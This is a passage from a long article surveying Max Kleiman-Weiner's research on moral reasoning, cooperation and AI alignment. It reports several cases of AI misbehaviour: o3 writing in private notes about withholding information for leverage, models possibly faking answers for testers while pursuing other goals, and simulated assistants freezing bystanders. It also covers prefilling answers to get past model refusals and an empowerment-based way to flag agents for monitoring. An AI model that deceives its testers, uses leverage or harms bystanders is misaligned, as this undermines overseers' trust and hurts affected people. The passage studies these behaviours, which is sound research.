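The main difficulty is that many people won't bargain at all. About 60 percent of participants in the first experiment rejected every act they judged, and 42 percent in the second wanted Hank to turn the stranger away. Levine and colleagues accept that some people may just follow the rule, but suggest that others may be bargaining in a way the experiment can't detect, either because they give great weight to keeping rules in general or imagine a neighbor who would refuse any sum. They point out that most participants did allow the damage when it would save Hank's son.

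This reply alone would protect the theory from almost any result, but it also implies that people who refuse because they expect an outraged neighbor should relent on learning that he would agree. A third experiment partly tested this. Participants were more likely to favor accepting the money and sharing it if the neighbor was reasonable and would probably agree than if he was unreasonable and would probably refuse. The result was inconclusive in a first attempt with 145 people but clear in a repeat with 582. Nobody has yet tested whether the people who refused everything would relent if told that the neighbor would be happy with the deal.

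The researchers think virtual bargaining works only when a few people are affected, since nobody can imagine a negotiation among thousands. They suggest that universalization may serve as a shortcut in larger groups, because if everyone could take the same liberty without harm, everyone would probably agree to it.

### Contractualism and AI alignment

Levine later developed this suggestion into a general theory, resource-rational contractualism. According to this theory, the ideal is what everyone affected would agree to, and people approximate it with less demanding methods, such as rules, universalization and virtual bargaining, depending on the time and information they have. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems that do the same. Tenenbaum is one of the paper's twelve authors, but Kleiman-Weiner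 is not, so the proposal extends a line of work he helped start but is not evidence of his views.

In their formulation, an AI system should choose the method m that maximizes

E[Π Δu_i(x_m) − C(m, x_m)]

where x_m is the arrangement that the method arrives at, Δu_i is how much person i gains from it, C is the cost of using the method, and E is the expected value. The gains are multiplied together, so an arrangement that gives one person nothing scores zero, however much it gives the others.

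They tested the idea on 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent should open a protected file belonging to a collaborator it can't contact. Language models told to follow rules wrote little and did well on easy cases, but often failed on hard ones, where breaking the rule would benefit everyone. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. Models told to first pick a method fell in between. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist standard, so the scores show that the models could carry out the reasoning, but not whether its answers are morally right.

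Other researchers dispute that the theory describes how people reason about morality. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that the mind's computing capacity alone does not determine which kind of moral reasoning people use.

### Too Many Cooks

Virtual bargaining concerns what people would agree to if they could talk. Teammates often have to divide up work without talking, and Kleiman-Weiner and his students Rose Wang and Sarah Wu studied how they might do so. Their paper *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu et al., 2020), written with Tenenbaum, the sociologist James Evans and the computer scientist David Parkes, used simple grid kitchens inspired by the video game *Overcooked*.

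To make a salad, the simulated cooks have to chop a tomato and a lettuce, put both on a plate and deliver it. Each can carry only one thing at a time. Sometimes they should work separately, but if a counter divides the kitchen and only one of them can reach the knife, they have to work together on the chopping. They also have to keep out of each other's way.

The researchers' method, Bayesian Delegation, has each cook consider every possible allocation of cooks to subtasks. With two cooks and two subtasks there are four: one each, in either order, or both on the same one. Before anyone moves, allocations that the team could finish quickly get a higher probability. Each cook then uses inverse planning to update these probabilities:

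P(ta | H) ∝ P(ta) × Π P(a_t | s_t, ta)

Here ta is an allocation, H is everything that has happened so far, and a_t is what the cooks did at time t when the kitchen was in state s_t. Suppose a cook thinks her partner is equally likely to be going for the tomato or the lettuce, and he takes a step that is four times as likely if he wants the lettuce as if he wants the tomato. The probability of lettuce rises to 80 percent, and a second such step raises it to 94 percent.

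Each cook then takes the most probable allocation of subtasks and does her part. If the two cooks have different subtasks, she plans a route around the other. If they share one, she makes a joint plan and carries out her half, as in Kleiman-Weiner's 2016 grid games. Like the Bayesian Reciprocator, the cooks reason only from what everyone has seen.

The researchers compared this method with four simpler ones across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. A run ended after 100 time steps if the dish wasn't ready.

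| Method | How it differs | Average steps, two cooks | Average steps, three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Fixed Beliefs | Never updates its first estimates | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform Priors | Starts with all allocations equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Divide and Conquer | Never shares a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Greedy | Ignores what others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 |

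With two cooks, a sensible first guess about who should do what mattered much more than watching the partner, since the method that never updated its guess was only about two steps slower. Watching became more valuable with a third cook, when the cooks had more chances to get in each other's way. Bayesian Delegation also had the best average when paired with cooks using other methods, at 48.3 steps, but Uniform Priors averaged 48.8, so the difference could be chance.

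In a separate test, 45 people watched the opening moves of six scenes and judged who was doing what. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgments better than any of the other methods.

A cook that had passed the lettuce across the counter couldn't tell that its part was done and that it could move on. The researchers also expected the method to struggle in large groups, which they thought would need norms and hierarchies. They gave the cooks the list of subtasks for each recipe because standard methods that had to learn the whole recipe by trial and error never succeeded with the computing power available.

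The paper won the Cognitive Science Society's 2020 modeling prize for higher cognition and, the same year, the best paper award at the Cooperative AI workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It was published in a journal in 2021.

### Cooperating in unfamiliar kitchens

Later work on *Overcooked* mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. A program that practices only with a copy of itself tends to settle on arbitrary habits, such as always circling the kitchen clockwise, and plays badly with a partner who has different habits. Researchers usually addressed this by training the program with many different partners in a single kitchen.

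Kleiman-Weiner's Washington lab took the opposite approach in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025). They had a program practice only with itself, but in constantly changing kitchens, using a generator that can produce about 10^17 layouts. The idea is that a habit suited to one layout is useless in the next, so the program has to learn something more general about working together.

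They trained this program and the programs they compared it with for the same 3 billion steps, then paired them with unfamiliar partners in 100 new kitchens. The two comparison programs designed to work with new partners had each been trained in a single kitchen, and both scored zero. The new program could cook in these kitchens, though a version with extra training in one kitchen lost some of this ability.

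Eighty people then played with the programs in two kitchens that the new program had not trained in. It scored higher than a rival trained with many partners, but lower than E3T, the best existing method, which had trained in those kitchens. People still rated the new program as more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable to work with, though Jha and colleagues report a statistically significant lead over E3T only for the version with extra practice in the test kitchen. The new program also bumped into people least often, and the researchers suggest that getting out of people's way may have lowered its score.

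These results complicate the conclusion in the journal version of *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) that theory of mind is central to teamwork without a leader. The 2025 program worked well with strangers, though it wasn't designed to infer what its partner wanted. It may have learned to make such inferences on its own, but the experiments did not test this. E3T, which scored highest with people, does include a component that predicts its partner's actions.

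## The University of Washington lab: language models, alignment and work with Zhijing Jin

Kleiman-Weiner has done most of his research on language models since moving to the University of Washington. The Computational Minds and Machines Lab lists three research topics on its website. The first, cooperation, continues his doctoral research and includes the question of whether a machine could cooperate with people as flexibly as a friend or colleague does. The second, social learning, covers how people learn from one another and build on that knowledge over generations, and whether AI will speed this up or "merely reinforce existing ideas and biases". The third, AI alignment and morality, covers how people come to have moral values and whether machines could acquire them too.

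During his doctorate, Kleiman-Weiner designed programs that were theories of the mind, so he knew what each part did. A language model learns its behavior from huge amounts of text, and nobody can determine its values by reading its code. The lab therefore studies these models much as psychologists study people, by putting them in situations and recording what they do.

The lab has also begun to question Kleiman-Weiner's earlier approach to theory of mind. In the 2025 paper *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Kunal Jha and others had an AI system model people as following short scripts, such as "cross the crosswalk", without inferring their beliefs and goals. Kleiman-Weiner wrote on Bluesky that this "challenges how we think about Theory of Mind".

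### Parenting AI

On the lab's website, Kleiman-Weiner compares alignment to raising children. He writes that people are still more capable than their AI agents and "parent" them through supervision and reinforcement. He asks how AI should take care of people once the roles reverse, in order to "protect and advance our autonomy". Obedience alone would not protect autonomy, since a carer who does everything a person asks can leave that person unable to do anything alone.

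He studies the same problem in human families as a fellow of the Jacobs Foundation, which funds research on how children learn and develop. A parent who zips up a child's coat gets everyone out the door sooner, but the child doesn't learn to use a zip. Kleiman-Weiner wants to model how caregivers weigh immediate help against long-term autonomy, and use the results to design both human and artificial care. The comparison with AI is limited because parents can step back as their children catch up with them, but people may never catch up with a more capable AI system.

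His ties to AI safety go back to his Harvard years, when the Future of Life Institute funded his work on fair cooperation. He now mentors at MATS. Two nonprofits, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, have supported his research on language models.

### Sharing a lake

Much of that research is with Zhijing Jin, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. As a doctoral student, she held fellowships from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. She and Kleiman-Weiner co-wrote a 2023 paper on whether language models can reason about causes. In 2024, they and Giorgio Piatti of ETH Zürich shared first authorship of a study on cooperation.

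Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had language models fish from a lake like the one in the universalization experiments. Five agents, all running on the same model, share the lake, which holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch. The program then reveals all the catches, the agents discuss them in plain English, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than five tons are left, the fish die out. A run lasts 12 months.

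The most that the group can take without shrinking next month's stock is

f(t) = max{x : 2(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

where h(t) is the stock in month t. This works out at half the stock, so with a full lake each agent can take 10 tons. Small excesses add up quickly. If each takes 12 tons, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when the five can no longer catch their 60 tons and the lake is empty. The researchers also used two other stories with the same arithmetic, about sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river.

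They tested 15 models, running each story five times. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full 12 months in 53 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 percent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40, Alibaba's Qwen-110B in 20 and the original GPT-4 in only 7. The rest never succeeded, and most of them used up the resource in the first month.

Many of the models seem to have misjudged the effect of their catch. Greed is also a possible explanation, but even a purely selfish agent would want fish next year. When asked to choose a catch on their own, outside the simulation, none of the models picked a sustainable amount more than about 30 percent of the time. Those that were better at working out the sustainable catch from their own guesses about what others would do also kept the lake's fish from running out for longer. Without discussion, the four best models overused the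 resource by 22 percent more.

Piatti and colleagues then tried universalization. They told each agent, in one sentence added to its memory, that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. On average the resource lasted four months longer. This is a large effect for one sentence, but the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which many of them could not calculate. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of thinking about everyone's actions from the benefit of having the right number. Giving agents the number without the "if everyone", or the reverse, would have tested the moral idea better.

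Cooperation was also fragile. The researchers let four GPT-4o agents interact for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 percent, though in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

These models are now old, and newer ones are far better at arithmetic, but results from other games suggest that greater ability does not by itself make a model cooperate. Researchers still use the simulation, for instance in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), and Jin has since studied whether elected leaders help groups of language models cooperate.

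The clearest example is *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), a MATS paper by Yadav, Black and Sourbut in which Kleiman-Weiner was not involved. The researchers told their agents to maximize the group's revenue, and the agents could help one another without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible result, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50 percent. In 39 percent of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The researchers point out that such notes may be rationalizations, but the contrast suggests that cooperation depends on how a developer trains a model as well as on how capable the model is.

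Longer memory can also reduce cooperation. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when shown one past round, but only 25 percent when shown 80. Google's Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost every time, however many rounds it was shown. Both had to answer without reasoning first. All of these models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for today's strongest ones.

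### Trolley problems in 107 languages

In his second large study with Jin, Kleiman-Weiner examined whose moral preferences language models share. The study builds on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from more than 200 countries made 40 million choices about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car must hit one of two people or groups, such as a boy or an elderly man. Kleiman-Weiner had worked with the experiment's creators before, including on a 2020 paper that found people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes.

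Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) wrote 460 trolley problems in English for *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* and used Google Translate to put them into 107 languages. Presenting the two options in both orders produced 98,440 questions. The researchers tested 19 models and measured how often each one spared humans over pets, more people over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. Because many models avoid such questions, the researchers started each answer with words to the effect that the car "should save" and let the model finish the sentence.

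Each model thus has six percentages, and so do the people who took part in the Moral Machine. The misalignment score is the distance between the two sets:

MIS = √Σ(p_human − p_model)²

The score runs from 0 for a perfect match to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of about 24 percentage points on each preference. GPT-4o mini did worst, mainly because it nearly always gave the same answer to the same kind of dilemma.

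That last result reflects how the score works as much as how the model behaves. The human percentages are averages over millions of people who disagree. If 80 percent of people would spare the larger group, a model that always spares it agrees with the majority every time but is scored as 20 points off. Many individual people would score badly too. The score therefore measures how well a model reproduces the spread of human opinion, which matters if one model is to serve everyone. It does not measure whether most people would accept the model's choices.

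Models answered differently in different languages. Llama 3.1 70B, which matched human preferences best overall, put more value on animals in Georgian and Filipino. But the models were generally no further from human preferences in languages with few speakers. Llama 3.1 70B's distance from human preferences was 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. This was a surprise, since language models usually do worse in less common languages. The comparison is rough because the Moral Machine recorded people's countries rather than their languages, so the researchers had to match countries to languages using numbers of speakers.

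Jin and colleagues stress that the human data show what people prefer, not what a car should do. The paper was a spotlight at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

### What answers to dilemmas can show

A model's choice between a boy and an elderly man doesn't reveal the reason for it, so Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, examined the reasons models gave in 640 dilemmas of this type. They distinguished 16 kinds of reason. Eight concern consequences, such as saving the most lives or those with the longest left to live, and eight concern duties, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the reasons, and its labels mostly agreed with human ones in a sample.

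Models leaned more towards consequence-based reasons when they explained a decision afterwards than when they reasoned before deciding. The share of consequence-based reasons minus the share of duty-based ones averaged 0.23 when models decided first, but only 0.05 when they reasoned first. Samway and colleagues conclude that models favor duties when reasoning in advance and consequences when justifying a decision. The shift is clear, but the claim about duties is too strong, because 0.05 means that the two kinds of reason were almost evenly balanced.

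Reasoning first also changed the decisions. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. Reasons given before a decision matched it more closely than reasons given afterwards, which suggests that the later explanations are partly made up to fit the decision.

The researchers present the dilemmas as artificial probes of how models reason, and warn against treating the answers as a guide to how a model will make real decisions. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, and a model could in principle give the answers its testers want while pursuing other goals. Small changes in wording can alter the result, and forcing a choice between two options may bring out different reasoning than an open question would.

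Another paper from the lab supports this caution. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025), Andy Liu and others, with Kleiman-Weiner as last author, generated situations in which two values conflict. Kleiman-Weiner reported that models put "protective" values, such as avoiding harm, first in multiple-choice questions but shifted toward "personal" ones, such as the user's freedom to choose, in conversation. A developer who tested a model only with multiple-choice questions would misjudge its priorities.

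### When helping one person disempowers another

If AI is to protect people's autonomy, its designers need some way to measure autonomy. One candidate is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens to it next. The version that Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors use is

E = I(A; S_H | S_0 = s)

where s is the current situation, A is the person's actions over the next H steps, S_H is the situation after those steps, and I is mutual information, or how much knowing the actions tells you about the outcome. Suppose a woman on a grid is equally likely to step in any of four directions. If each step leads to a different square, knowing her step tells you exactly which of four places she is in, and her empowerment one step ahead is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, either of those steps leaves her where she was, and the figure falls to 1.5 bits. If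 boxes block all four, it is zero.

Other researchers had proposed building assistants that maximize a person's empowerment. Such an assistant wouldn't have to guess what the person wants, because more empowerment should help with almost any goal. But those proposals mostly considered one assistant and one person. Kleiman-Weiner's student Claire Yang added a bystander and presented the work in 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers*. The team has since revised and retitled it.

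In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user and a bystander on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Each heads for a goal, scores a point on reaching it, and gets a new goal elsewhere. An assistant learns by trial and error to move the boxes so as to maximize the user's empowerment three steps ahead. Its reward doesn't depend on what happens to the bystander. The researchers count the bystander as disempowered if his empowerment over the whole run is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

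They compared this assistant with one that infers the user's goal and helps achieve it, testing each at four levels of ability on 100 random layouts per level. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
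| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could only push boxes sometimes got stuck on the bystander's goal. One that could also pull them built a narrow gap and stood in it. The goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander when he came near the user, probably because his movements got in the user's way. The empowerment-maximizing assistant had less reason to do this, since it already modeled the bystander as moving at random.

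The revised results are more favorable to empowerment than the original title. Maximizing empowerment produced fewer victims at every level of ability, though only the differences in the last two rows are statistically reliable. A more capable assistant was not always more harmful, perhaps because one that can move any box has more ways to help the user without hurting anyone else.

The choice of comparison inflates some of these figures. In one layout the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the assistant leaves him there because freeing him would not help the user. He is no worse off than he would be without an assistant, but he counts as disempowered because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let him out. Yang and colleagues call this harm by omission, but most people would distinguish it from freezing someone.

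The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user scored fewer points, and someone has to decide how much weight each person gets. Kleiman-Weiner's 2017 model of moral learning addressed this problem in children, and the Bayesian Reciprocator handles it by giving weight only to fellow cooperators.

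Empowerment can also measure the power of AI systems themselves. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), which appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, estimates an agent's empowerment from records of what it read and did. The method trains two predictors of later events, only one of which is given the agent's action. The more that information improves the prediction, the more the action mattered. In simple puzzles where the true value is known, the estimates followed it closely (correlations between 0.80 and 0.94), and agents with more empowerment generally did better at their tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that sudden high values could show when an agent most needs watching.

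### The lock-in hypothesis

People can also lose autonomy in what they think. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with an air of authority, and then learn from those people again once they have become more confident. Each user treats the model's view as independent evidence, though it is partly the user's own opinion. In their mathematical model, this double counting makes a group confident in a false belief if people and AI trust each other enough.

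To look for signs of this in real use, they analyzed a year of ChatGPT records from about 167,000 people. At each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to fall faster or rise more slowly. Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors call this early-stage evidence, because something else may have changed at the same time. The variety grew over the year among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The records also cover only the ideas people brought up with a chatbot, and people can talk about fewer things without coming to agree on them.
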